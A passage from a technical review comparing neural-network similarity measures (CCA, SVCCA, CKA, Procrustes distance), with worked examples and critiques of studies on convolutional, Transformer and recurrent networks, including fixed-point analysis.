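Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / k

where k is the number of neurons in the smaller layer (assuming that none is redundant). Both formulas add up the squared overlaps between patterns, but CKA first multiplies each overlap by the two patterns' variances.

CKA and CCA rank the example pairs in opposite orders because CKA weights each shared pattern by its strength in both layers. X and Y share only u₁, which has a squared strength of 100 in both, so it contributes 100 × 100 = 10,000 to CKA's numerator. X and Z share both patterns, but each is strong in one layer and weak in the other, so together they contribute 100 × 1 + 1 × 100 = 200. CCA gives each shared pattern a weight of 1, so it counts one match out of two for X and Y and two out of two for X and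 Z.

SVCCA at 99% ranks the pairs as CKA does, but only because its threshold happens to remove the weak patterns. If their strength in X and Y rises from 1 to 1.1, the strong pattern's share of the variance falls below 99%, so SVCCA keeps both patterns and its score drops from 1 to 0.5. CKA stays above 0.999 with the same change. It falls gradually as the weak patterns grow, and reaches 0.5 when all the patterns are equally strong.

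The weighting can also make CKA insensitive to the loss of a weak pattern that matters. In the earlier example of the cat, the dog and the truck, a layer that lacked the second component would respond identically to the cat and the dog, but its CKA with the original layer would still be 24/√(24² + 2²), or 0.997.

Cloos and colleagues derive a general rule. If noise of equal variance replaces component k of a layer, the CKA between the original and the altered layer is approximately

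Σᵢ≠ₖ λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

The drop in CKA depends on the square of the component's variance. In a layer with two components that carry 90% and 10% of the variance, replacing the smaller one with noise lowers CKA by only about 1%. The formula assumes that the noise hardly overlaps with the remaining components, which is reasonable when there are many inputs. Its predictions closely matched the scores that Cloos and colleagues computed on five sets of brain recordings.

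There is a continuous path from CCA to CKA. Canonical ridge is a form of CCA that reduces the influence of weak patterns by a chosen amount κ. It replaces each λ in the weighted sum with λ/(λ + κ). At κ = 0 every pattern has a weight of 1, as in CCA. As κ grows, the weights become proportional to λ, as in CKA. With the normalisation that Kornblith and colleagues use to connect the two, the example gives:

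| κ | X and Y | X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean squared CCA) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Very large (linear CKA) | 0.9999 | 0.02 |

The ranking reverses near κ = 1, the squared strength of the weak patterns. Kornblith and colleagues do not recommend canonical ridge for exploring networks, because having to choose κ makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous. But using CCA or CKA also amounts to choosing one end of the range of κ.

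### Should a measure ignore every linear change?

Kornblith and colleagues defend CKA's end of the range by appealing to how networks learn. The simplest case is a single linear neuron that reads the layer X and learns to produce a target y by gradient descent. Let r be the error that remains on each input and η the step size. For squared error, one step of training changes the error to

r_new = (I − ηXXᵀ)r

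Each step therefore multiplies the error along pattern uᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ. With η = 0.01, one step on X removes all the error along u₁ but only 1% of the error along u₂, which takes 69 steps to halve. On Z, the two rates are reversed. So although X and Z contain the same patterns, after ten steps a neuron trained on X has learned the distinction in u₁ and barely begun to learn the one in u₂, while a neuron trained on Z has done the reverse.

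Rotating the activations does not change the Gram matrix XXᵀ in the equation, so a neuron whose weights start at zero makes the same predictions at every training step. In this simple case, the Gram matrix contains everything about the layer that affects training. Real networks are not linear, but Kornblith and colleagues point to similar results for infinitely wide networks. They also cite the popularity of batch normalisation, which rescales activations, as a sign that scale matters for ordinary networks.

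They argue further that a component's strength carries useful information in trained networks. The largest components recur across random seeds, and distances between activations depend mainly on them. Some methods for generating images or transferring an artistic style use these distances to measure how similar two pictures are. CCA does not distinguish agreement on a large component from agreement on a small one. For example, a layer [10u₃, u₂] shares only its weak pattern with X. Plain CCA gives this pair 0.5, the same as X and Y, while CKA gives it 0.0001.

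The opposing argument is that the next layer's weights can compensate for any invertible linear change to the activations. Suppose the next layer computes f(XW + b), where W is its weights, b its constants and f its activation function. If we replace X with XA, for any invertible matrix A, and W with A⁻¹W, the output stays the same because XAA⁻¹W = XW. The rescaling that turns X into Z is one such change. Raghu and colleagues wanted this invariance so that they could compare layers with no natural alignment, such as those of different architectures.

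Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten multiplies its output by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten cancels the change. The rescaled network computes the same function as the original, yet CKA between their hidden layers can be well below 1.

A measure that ignores rotations (including reflections) and the scale of each neuron must also ignore every other invertible linear change, as Kornblith and colleagues point out. This is because the singular value decomposition breaks any such change into a rotation, a separate rescaling of each axis and another rotation.

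Kornblith and colleagues also found a case in which the scale of individual neurons is systematic. They trained Transformer networks on translation from different random seeds and compared their encoders, the parts that read the input text. The encoders alternate between two kinds of sublayer, and each channel is rescaled separately before a sublayer's main operation. After this rescaling, CKA scores form a checkerboard pattern that follows the alternation and is consistent across networks. CCA cannot detect the pattern because rescaling channels does not change its scores. The pattern is good evidence that training sets the scales in a regular way, but the scales may not affect the network's function, since the weights that follow could compensate for them.

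The next-layer argument is exact, but the next layers of two separately trained networks may not compensate for each other's scales. With enough inputs, a high CCA score shows that the same patterns are available in both layers. The training argument supports using CKA to compare which patterns each layer makes prominent and easy to learn from. A low CKA score alone does not show that two networks compute different functions.

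Regardless of this dispute, CKA has the practical advantage that the theorem about layers with as many neurons as inputs does not apply to it. The faint third neurons that raised plain CCA for X and Y to 1 leave CKA at 0.9999. Kornblith and colleagues also found that CKA was much better than SVCCA at matching corresponding layers of convolutional networks trained from different seeds. However, the standard estimate of CKA is biased upwards when there are few inputs.

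### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance has the same tolerance for rotation as CKA but gives less weight to strong patterns. It is the distance left between two sets of activations after the best rotation of one onto the other, with reflections allowed:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all orthogonal Q

If one layer has fewer neurons, extra columns of zeros make the sizes match. There is an exact solution:

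d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) centre both sets of activations and scale them to length 1 before computing the distance, so the activations' overall magnitude doesn't affect it. In the example, the squared distance is then 0.02 between X and Y and 1.60 between X and Z.

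Cloos and colleagues convert the Procrustes distance into a cosine, ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ × ‖Y‖), which is easier to compare with CKA. It gives 0.99 for X and Y and 0.20 for X and Z. The ranking is the same as with CKA, but the scores are less extreme because singular values enter this formula unsquared. When noise replaces one component, the cosine falls in proportion to the component's variance, while CKA falls in proportion to the variance squared. For a component that holds 10% of the variance, the cosine falls by about 10% and CKA by about 1%. In one set of monkey recordings, Cloos and colleagues found that high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

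Procrustes distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two layers is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. One minus CKA can violate this rule. Take a fourth layer, M = [10u₁, 10u₂], in which both patterns are strong. One minus CKA is 0.29 between X and M and 0.29 between M and Z, but 0.98 between X and Z, which is more than the total of 0.58 through M. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* warns that this can mislead clustering methods, which assume that two items close to a third are close to each other. Scores based on average canonical correlation have the same defect, including those that Maheswaranathan and colleagues converted into distances for their map of recurrent networks. Using the angle whose cosine is the score, instead of one minus the score, fixes the problem for both CKA and average canonical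 correlation.

The table lists which changes to one layer's activations leave each measure unaltered, assuming that every method centres the activations first:

| Change to the activations | Plain CCA | SVCCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant to a neuron | Unaltered | Unaltered | Unaltered | Unaltered |
| Reordering the neurons | Unaltered | Unaltered | Unaltered | Unaltered |
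| Rotation or reflection | Unaltered | Unaltered | Unaltered | Unaltered |
| Multiplying all activations by the same number | Unaltered | Unaltered | Unaltered | Unaltered only if scaled to length 1 first |
| Rescaling each neuron separately | Unaltered | Unaltered only if the retained subspace stays the same | Altered | Altered |
| Any other invertible linear change | Unaltered | Unaltered only if the retained subspace stays the same | Altered | Altered |

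## The case that the scores show what networks learn in common

The first view of SVCCA and CKA is that two networks' neurons differ mostly because the networks happened to start with different weights, and that the scores measure what the networks have learned in common. Li and colleagues found in 2015 that groups of neurons in different networks span the same low-dimensional subspaces, even where individual neurons do not correspond. SVCCA later let researchers find such subspaces and check whether they matter.

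### Shared directions and the order of learning

Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and used SVCCA to rank the directions that corresponding layers shared. They restricted a layer's output to the top few directions and passed the result to the rest of the network without retraining. In a layer of 512 neurons, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. Matching that accuracy took far more than 25 individual neurons, whether chosen at random or for their high activation.

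The 25 directions came from comparing two networks, so what the networks had in common was nearly enough to do the task. However, SVCCA first keeps only the directions with high variance, and the experiment did not test one network's largest principal components as a baseline. Those might have preserved accuracy equally well, in which case the 25 directions would matter because of their high variance, whether or not a second network shares them.

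Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer during training with the same layer at the end. Except for the very top layers, those nearer the input reached their final form sooner. This suggested a method called Freeze Training, which stops updating the lower layers partway through training. It saved computation and appeared to improve accuracy on new images, which is good evidence that the lower layers had settled. But the order in which one network's layers settle does not show whether another network learns the same thing. When Raghu and colleagues compared two trained networks, the first and last layers were similar but the middle layers differed.

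Another experiment linked the scores to the classes a network was learning. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the researchers measured how closely each layer correlated with the output for a given class. The correlation rose in earlier layers for fire engines than for four dog breeds, and breeds that look alike had nearly identical correlations throughout the network.

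### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test of the measures. If two networks differ only in their random seed, the third layer of one should resemble the third layer of the other more than the second or the fourth. They trained ten such networks, each with ten layers, on CIFAR-10. For every layer of each network except the output layer, they found the most similar layer in each of the other networks and counted how often it was the layer at the same depth.

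They repeated the test on the 12-sublayer encoders of their ten translation Transformers. Here they took the activations from four different positions within a sublayer, so the table gives the lowest and highest results:

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| Plain CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
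| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.4 of the median distance | 99.1% | 89.1–98.1% |

On the convolutional networks, linear CKA almost always found the right layer. SVCCA did roughly as well as random guessing, which would succeed about 11% of the time with nine layers to choose from, and changing its truncation threshold did not help. HSIC, which is CKA without the normalisation, found the right layer only 22.2% of the time.

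Plain CCA's 1.4% is far below chance, so the method must systematically favour the wrong layers, and layer size is a likely reason. If every filter at every position counts as a neuron, the first layer of these networks has 16,384 neurons and some later ones have 2,304. Over the 50,000 training images, even a random subspace of 16,384 dimensions would account for about a third of the variance in any pattern, while one of 2,304 dimensions would account for about 5%. A measure that doesn't take the strength of patterns into account would therefore tend to pick the widest layers.

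The results for Transformers support this explanation. Their layers all have the same width, and the test used 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words) as inputs. All the measures scored far above the 8% expected from guessing, and plain CCA with squared correlations beat linear CKA at three of the four positions. SVCCA's failure on the convolutional networks is therefore poor evidence that their layers have little in common. CKA's success on those networks also does not show that it is the better measure for every network.

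### Comparisons across datasets, widths and depths

Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to compare networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with 100 classes instead of ten. The two groups had similar early layers but different later ones, and both were much less similar to untrained networks. These results are consistent with early layers learning general visual features and later layers learning the particular task. The early similarity depends on training but does not require the same labels. It may still depend on the images, since both collections contain the same kind of photographs.

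Kornblith and colleagues also found that, in the layer just before the output, two networks with different seeds shared a subspace of about ten dimensions, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. This subspace was made up mainly of the largest principal components. When they computed CKA separately for the images of each class, the scores were similar to those for all images together, so the networks are similar in how they arrange images within a class as well as in how they separate the classes.

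Networks trained from different seeds were more alike when they were wider. As the number of channels per layer grew, the CKA between them approached 1, levelling off sooner in early layers than in later ones. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio had found the same trend with PWCCA. One interpretation is that wide networks have room to learn all the useful features, so what they learn depends less on their starting weights. But adding neurons can also raise the similarity that unrelated layers show by chance, so the trend alone does not establish this.

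Networks with and without batch normalisation learned similar representations, although one type reached 93.9% accuracy and the other 91.5%. CKA also matched layers between networks with and without residual connections, which are shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. None of the other measures showed a meaningful correspondence between different architectures.

Kornblith and colleagues checked CKA against an independent measurement by comparing layers within a single network. They made networks deeper by repeating layers. Accuracy rose from 93.9% with 10 layers to 94.8% with 18, then fell to 91.3% with 66. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers had very high CKA similarity to the last one. They then trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer. Its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the layers with high similarity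 to the last one were adding nothing that the classifier could use.

### Telling trained networks from untrained ones

If the scores reflect learning, they should separate trained networks from untrained ones. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, tested eight similarity measures on 19 vision models, including convolutional networks, such as AlexNet and ResNet, and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The set consisted of models trained on ImageNet and versions of four architectures with random weights. The comparison mostly used the layer just before the output.

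The researchers measured separation with a statistic called d′. Let A be the scores for pairs of trained models and B the scores for pairs in which only one model is trained. Then

d′ = (mean of A − mean of B) / √((variance of A + variance of B) / 2)

A value of 0 means no separation on average, and a value of 3 means the two averages are three typical spreads apart. Averaged over the datasets, Procrustes distance scored 3.73, plain CCA 0.57 and linear regression 0.55. Linear CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA were the three measures that separated the groups best.

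Bo and colleagues then tested whether the measures agreed with the models' behaviour. They used 20 datasets, including sketches, silhouettes, distorted photographs, flowers and faces. For each model, they trained a linear classifier on the activations and compared its answers with those of the other models' classifiers. Nine behavioural measures covered the strength of the response to each class, the kinds of confusion between classes, and which images each model got right. The correlation between similarity scores and behaviour was 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear regression and 0.22 for plain CCA.

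The behavioural measures easily separated trained from untrained models, with an average d′ of at least 1.68. They hardly separated convolutional networks from transformers, with the best measure reaching a d′ of 0.61. For this set of models, training affected behaviour much more than architecture did, and CKA and Procrustes distance reflected that difference.

These results are weaker evidence about finer differences. The 19 models include untrained ones, so a measure could correlate well with behaviour mainly by distinguishing trained networks from untrained ones. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only coarse distinctions and did not fully explore small changes in architecture or initialisation. CCA may also have been at a disadvantage, because most of the datasets had 1,280 images or fewer, while most of the layers had at least 2,048 features. Plain CCA cannot tell layers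 apart when they have more features than there are images, unless the number of features is reduced first.

### When the similarity appears

Networks could resemble each other because they have all found a good solution to the task, or because they saw similar data and started from similar architectures. The timing of the similarity helps to distinguish these explanations. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of vision networks from different seeds and compared them after each epoch (a full pass through the training data), using Procrustes alignment rather than CKA or SVCCA. Nearly all the similarity appeared within the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked.

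The same pattern held for networks trained without labels, and for Pythia, a family of language models. Similarity between Pythia models peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens of training text, but the models kept getting better at predicting the next word up to 300 billion. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the networks' similarity comes mostly from shared input statistics, architecture and early training dynamics, and much less from the solution they reach at the end of training.

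The finding counts against reading a high score as a sign that two networks have arrived at the same finished solution. The networks may still have learned a good deal before they became similar, because an epoch of ImageNet contains over a million images and the study did not establish when in the first epoch the similarity appeared. Procrustes alignment may also miss later changes that matter for the task.

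Kapoor and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the contravariance principle, the idea that hard tasks have few good solutions, so networks that solve them must be alike. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, have since proved a version of that principle. Their first theorem applies to two networks whose activations are the same up to a linear change at two adjacent layers. A ReLU neuron's response bends where its input crosses zero, and an invertible linear change cannot remove the bend. So for every neuron whose bend affects the next layer, the other network must have a neuron that bends in the same place. Their second theorem shows that if two minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task and match linearly at the final layer, they must match at every earlier layer too.

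Yamins and Nayebi infer that the choice of similarity measure matters little when the task is hard enough. The theorems support this only for networks whose layers have few neurons beyond what the task requires. The guaranteed share of matching neurons is at least m/d, where m is the smallest number of bending neurons the task requires in a layer and d is the layer's width. If a task requires 50 such neurons and the layer has 512, the guarantee covers about 10% of them. Raghu and colleagues' finding that 25 directions can nearly replace 512 neurons suggests that ordinary networks have many more neurons than they need. In the layer-matching test, the choice of measure changed the success rate from 1.4% to 99.3% on the same networks.

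The theorems also do not cover how networks become similar during training, so they do not directly contradict Kapoor and colleagues. Other recent work suggests that the data and the range of tasks influence similarity. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained networks on data with independently drawn noise and found that their similarity depended on the noise level and the number of training examples. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) used training data from seven geometric tasks about the coordinates of 5,075 cities and found that training on several tasks together produced convergent representations. Both results fit the view that networks become similar when their training leaves them fewer alternatives.

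Similarity also depends on the inputs used for the comparison. When Kapoor and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on 17 altered sets of images, such as sketches and silhouettes, the early layers were as similar as on the original images, but the later layers were less similar. Similarity in the later layers was highest on the image sets that the networks classified most accurately. Networks with a high similarity score on familiar images may therefore still differ on unfamiliar ones.

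### What the layer-matching test assumes

The layer-matching test counts any match other than the corresponding layer as an error. This assumes that networks trained from different seeds divide their computation among layers in the same way. If they do not, an accurate measure could fail the test. Kornblith and colleagues regard the assumption as part of an intuitive notion of similarity, but concede that measuring similarity is an "ill-defined" problem.

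The assumption looks sound for their convolutional networks. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, which would be very unlikely if the layers did not correspond. Kapoor and colleagues found the same ordering with Procrustes alignment and with soft matching, which pairs neurons without rotating the activations. The ordering also held between different architectures and between Pythia models of different depths. Kapoor and colleagues credit the earlier finding to CCA and SVCCA, although those measures failed on convolutional networks.

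Studies of other language models have found a looser correspondence. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) describes a method that learns which layers of one model best reconstruct each layer of another. The best reconstruction generally combined several layers, which a search for a single best match would miss. Most of the weight fell near layers at the same relative depth, but the middle layers curved away from this pattern when the models differed in depth, and the pattern was less clear for pairs that included Google's Gemma.

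How much similarity is found also depends on the type of mapping. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) tested how often a text's representation in one language model could identify the same text in another, where chance was about 3%. In the middle layers, a separate linear map for each pair of models succeeded 56% to 67% of the time. Rotating the models' 100 largest components into one shared space succeeded only 26% to 40% of the time there, and did better than the linear maps only at the final layer and at the input layer, where shared words inflated the result. The middle layers therefore had much in common that rotation alone missed. Rotations don't change CKA scores but other linear maps do, so CKA could underestimate this similarity.

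Even a perfect result in the test would not show that corresponding layers are highly similar, or that training made them match. The test compares layers only by rank, so the corresponding layer can rank first with a low score if the others score lower still. A layer's position may also be recognisable from the architecture alone. In Kornblith and colleagues' convolutional networks, even before training, some layers reduce the resolution of the image, and successive layers combine information from larger areas of it. Kapoor and colleagues found that early convolutional layers align well even in untrained networks, because they compute nearly linear functions of the image. To show that the matches depend on learning, one would have to run the test on untrained networks and find that it fails. Kornblith and colleagues plotted CKA scores between untrained networks but did not report a matching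 accuracy for them.

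## The case that the scores show how a network was built

Much of the evidence that networks learn things in common comes from networks with the same architecture, which makes it hard to tell how much the architecture contributes to a score. Maheswaranathan and colleagues varied the architecture and several other modelling choices while keeping the task the same. In maps of the SVCCA and CKA scores, the networks grouped by architecture and activation function, although all of them did the task well.

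Neuroscience researchers train recurrent networks on the kinds of task they give to animals, then compare the networks' activity with brain recordings, often using CCA. Several groups have reported striking similarities, even though artificial networks work very differently from brains at the level of cells and wiring. Maheswaranathan and colleagues point out that the meaning of such a match depends on whether the shared property varies with a network's architecture. If it does, the match might reveal something about how the brain circuit is organised. If every architecture develops the property, the task probably determines it, and we should expect it in any brain that does the same task. They call properties of this second kind "universal", a term from physics, where materials as different as water and magnets behave identically in certain respects near a phase transition.

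### 2,880 networks per task

The study used four architectures: the vanilla network, the LSTM, the GRU and the update-gate recurrent network (UGRNN). The UGRNN is the simplest of the gated ones:

hₜ = g · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − g) · c

Here c is the new state that a vanilla network would compute, and g is the gate, a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron. A neuron whose gate is near 1 keeps its old activation, and one whose gate is near 0 behaves like a neuron in a vanilla network. The network recomputes g at every step from its old state and the current input. The GRU has a second gate that controls how much of the old state enters c. The LSTM has three gates and keeps two lists of activations instead of one, and the researchers define its state as both lists.

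Each of the four architectures came in a ReLU version and a tanh version, though the gates always used a sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1. The researchers also varied the number of neurons (64, 128 or 256) and the strength of L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights (four values from 0.00001 to 0.01). This gives 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 96 configurations. For each one, they used random search to find a good learning-rate schedule and limit on the size of the gradients, then trained 30 networks from different random seeds. They therefore trained 2,880 networks for each of the three tasks.

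The search gave every configuration a fair chance to learn, but as a result two architectures may differ in their learning rates as well as in their equations, and the study does not separate their effects. Both are modelling choices, so this matters little for the general claim that such choices affect the scores, but it matters more for the narrower claim that the architecture itself is responsible.

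### Three tasks that need a memory

In the 3-bit memory task, three input channels are usually at 0 but occasionally carry a pulse of +1 or −1. Each of the network's three outputs must show the last pulse on its own channel and ignore the other two. If channel 2 last received −1, output 2 must stay at −1 until a +1 arrives on that channel. The three outputs have 2³ = 8 possible combinations. A trial lasts 100 time steps, and an input has a 5% chance of flipping at each step.

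In the sine wave task, the network receives a number x between 0 and 1 and must produce a sine wave of frequency 0.04x + 0.01 for 500 steps. The highest frequency is five times the lowest. Since x stays constant during a trial, the network has to generate the rhythm itself.

In context-dependent integration, the network receives two streams of random numbers and a context signal that picks out one of them. It must output the running total of that stream and ignore the other. If the chosen stream begins 0.5, −1.2, 0.9, the correct outputs are 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2. Each trial lasts 30 steps, and the numbers in each stream vary around a fixed average between −1 and 1. Unlike the three bits, the total can take any value, so the network needs an analogue memory.

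### The SVCCA settings

The researchers say they kept enough principal components to retain about 95% of the variance, rather than the usual 99%. The paper reports no results for other thresholds, so it does not show whether the grouping depends on this choice.

The paper's appendix appears to describe SVCCA incorrectly. It arranges the activations with one row per test input, factors them as H = USVᵀ, and applies CCA to the truncated right singular vectors, which are columns of V. In this arrangement, V records how much each neuron contributes to each component and contains nothing about individual inputs. The layers X = [10u₁, u₂] and Y = [10u₁, u₃] from the earlier example have the same V, the identity matrix, although their weak neurons respond to different inputs. The patterns over the shared inputs are in U, the left singular vectors. *The Geometry of Updates* also puts inputs in rows,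 and its definition of SVCCA correctly keeps the columns of U.

The mistake is probably only in the write-up. The official SVCCA tutorial, as notebook.community reproduces it, stores activations the other way round, with one row per neuron, and the right singular vectors are correct in that layout. If the researchers had followed their appendix literally, treating components as datapoints and neurons as variables, they would have had fewer datapoints than variables. Every canonical correlation would then have been 1, and the maps could not have shown any groups.

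A smaller ambiguity is how the cutoff is set. The appendix describes it as a number of components, R, that the user sets for both networks, but a 95% threshold would usually keep different numbers of components in different networks, so the two rules can give different scores.

### How the networks group

For each task, the researchers drew one map of the SVCCA distances between tanh networks, coloured by architecture, and another of the distances between vanilla networks, coloured by activation function. On all three tasks, the networks clustered by architecture on the first map and by activation function on the second. The sine wave results leave out the ReLU version of the LSTM, which did not train effectively.

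Each map varies one of these two choices and holds the other fixed, so an effect of the activation function cannot be mistaken for an effect of the architecture. However, the maps omit some combinations, so they do not show, for example, whether ReLU networks also group by architecture. They also do not mark networks by size or regularisation, so it is unclear how much those choices matter.

The grouping is most surprising in the 3-bit memory task, because the networks look alike there. When the researchers plotted the networks' states along the largest principal components, the states moved between roughly the corners of a cube in every architecture. In the sine wave task, the states of every architecture traced circles, one for each frequency, separated along a third dimension. The plots showed obvious differences only in the integration task.

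Two networks can look alike in such a plot and still get a low SVCCA score. Suppose that they share three directions, one per memory bit, each with a variance of 10. Each network also has five directions with a variance of 1 that the other lacks. Keeping 95% of each network's variance takes seven directions, of which only three match, so the SVCCA score is 3/7, or 0.43. The CKA score is 0.98, because CKA gives high-variance directions much more weight.

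If differences of this kind fully explained the groups, we might expect the groups to fade under CKA. The appendix repeats the comparison with CKA, and the networks again group by architecture and activation function on all three tasks. This is good evidence that the grouping is not peculiar to SVCCA. It is weaker evidence that the differences are large, because a map shows relative distances. Groups can look equally distinct whether the scores range from 0.97 to 0.99 or from 0.3 to 0.9.

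Maheswaranathan and colleagues give no table of average scores within and between groups. One reviewer found their maps convincing in most cases but called the evidence "qualitative only" and asked for a number to summarise it. The published paper still relies on maps and colour-coded distance tables. A reader can see from them that groups exist, but can't work out how much of the variation in scores is due to architecture, or compare this with the effect of the random seed.

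The same reviewer noted that the vanilla network is a special case of the other architectures. A UGRNN, for example, behaves almost exactly like a vanilla network if its gates stay near 0, so it can very closely approximate any solution that a vanilla network of the same size can represent. If the two still end up in separate groups, the likely reason is that training steers them towards different solutions.

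Theory also gives some reason to expect the activation function to matter. Maheswaranathan and colleagues cite a proof that deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear activation function, all have the same representational geometry if they solve a task optimally with the smallest possible weights. The proof does not cover ReLU or tanh networks, so their geometry could vary even when they do the same task equally well.

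### Fixed points

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also compared the networks' dynamics, meaning how the state changes from one step to the next, and found much more agreement there. They looked for fixed points, which are states that a recurrent network stays in, or leaves only very slowly, while its input is constant. They did not infer from the groups that each architecture solves the tasks in its own way.

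A network with a single tanh neuron illustrates the idea. Suppose that with no input the neuron follows hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁). It has three fixed points, at 0 and at about 0.96 and −0.96. A small displacement from 0 roughly doubles at every step, so 0 is unstable. A small displacement from 0.96 or −0.96 shrinks to about a sixth of its size at every step, so both are stable. The neuron can store one bit because it ends up at 0.96 if it starts slightly above 0 and at −0.96 if it starts slightly below.

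For a full network, the analysis has five steps:

1. Hold the input constant. Inputs that define the condition, such as the context signal or the requested frequency, keep their values. Inputs that vary over time, such as the pulses and the random numbers, are zero.
2. Search numerically for states h\* that the update rule leaves nearly unchanged, so that h\* ≈ F(h\*, x\*), where x\* is the constant input.
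3. Approximate the network near each fixed point by a linear rule, hₜ ≈ h\* + J(hₜ₋₁ − h\*). The table J, called the Jacobian, lists how much each neuron's next activation changes if any neuron's current activation changes slightly.
4. Find the eigenvalues of J. Each is a factor that multiplies a displacement in a particular direction at every step. If all of them are smaller than 1 in size, the fixed point is stable.
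5. Summarise the fixed points as a graph, and measure the distance between two networks by comparing their graphs.

In the 3-bit memory task, the graph shows where the state goes after it leaves each fixed point. The researchers started the network a small distance from a fixed point 100 times and counted how often it moved to each of the others. A stable fixed point has only an arrow back to itself, while an unstable one has arrows to two or more neighbours. The graph shows how the fixed points connect, which is their topology, but not where they lie in activation space.

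Three copies of the tanh neuron would be an idealised solution to this task. Together they have 27 fixed points. Eight are stable and form the corners of a cube. The other 19 are unstable. Those at the middles of the edges are unstable in one direction, those at the middles of the faces in two, and the one at the centre in three. The trained network that the researchers show in detail has the same arrangement, with eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits, and unstable ones that guide the state to the right corner after a pulse.

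Tolmachev and Engel (2025) point out in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* that a single ReLU neuron cannot hold two stable states, so a ReLU network needs a larger circuit for each bit. The transitions between its fixed points can still be the same as in a tanh network, even though its activations are arranged quite differently.

The researchers again drew maps, this time from the distances between graphs:

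| Task | SVCCA and CKA maps | Fixed-point map by architecture | Fixed-point map by activation function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit memory | Groups by architecture and activation function | Very similar across architectures | Very similar across activation functions |
| Sine wave | Groups by architecture and activation function | No systematic groups | No systematic groups |
| Integration | Groups by architecture and activation function | No strong groups | Groups |

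For the sine wave, every network had one fixed point per requested frequency, in the middle of the circle that the state traced. The Jacobian there had a single pair of complex eigenvalues, which make the state turn around the fixed point by a constant angle at each step. At 3.6 degrees per step, for example, a cycle takes 100 steps. The angle closely matched the requested frequency in all architectures, with small but systematic differences between them. The researchers take these differences to mean that the architectures rely to different degrees on the nonlinear part of the dynamics, which a linear approximation misses.

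Integration needs a line attractor, which is a row of closely spaced fixed points, one for each value that the running total might take. The researchers linked neighbouring fixed points into a graph for each context, and here the graphs did group by activation function. So even the topological comparison, which supports the claim of a shared solution in the other tasks, showed a difference between ReLU and tanh networks in this one.

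The eigenvalues also differed between architectures in the integration task. To keep a running total, a network needs an eigenvalue of about 1. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, only 4% of the first number would remain after 30 steps. Vanilla networks had one eigenvalue near 1 and used a single direction to store the total. Gated networks had many eigenvalues near 1 and spread the total over many directions. The researchers confirmed this by removing directions from the linear approximation one at a time, starting with those with the smallest eigenvalues, and measuring how well the rest could add an input of size 1 to the total.

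The UGRNN's update rule may explain this, because a gate near 1 makes each neuron copy most of its old activation, which pushes many eigenvalues towards 1 at once. Maheswaranathan and colleagues regard this as the same strategy in more dimensions. But the extra dimensions change the geometry substantially, so SVCCA and CKA scores should reflect the difference.

The agreement in topology is also less impressive if each task can be solved in only a few ways. One of Maheswaranathan and colleagues' reviewers suspected that each task had only one possible strategy, in which case the shared topology "could be somewhat trivial". For example, a network that reliably remembers eight combinations must have something like eight stable states. Another reviewer argued that where every network has one fixed point per condition, as in the sine wave task, the graphs would probably be identical because of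 the task's structure rather than anything the networks learned. That reviewer thought the important feature of the sine wave task was the loop that the network's state repeats, not the fixed point inside it.

The method also excludes some differences between networks before comparing them. It can compare only graphs with equal numbers of fixed points, so in the 3-bit memory task the researchers discarded the networks whose number differed from the most common one. They discarded fewer than 10% of the networks, but these are the ones most likely to have learned a different solution.

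Still, the contrast between the two kinds of map supports the view that similarity scores respond to differences that need not affect the overall plan of a computation. *DFORM* (2024) describes a later case in which SVCCA clearly separated two types of recurrent network whose dynamics were quite similar. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* likewise found that four factors that affect how much networks' dynamics vary do not constrain their SVCCA similarity in the same way. Tolmachev and Engel, however, dispute that a shared topology means a shared solution.

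### Trained and untrained networks

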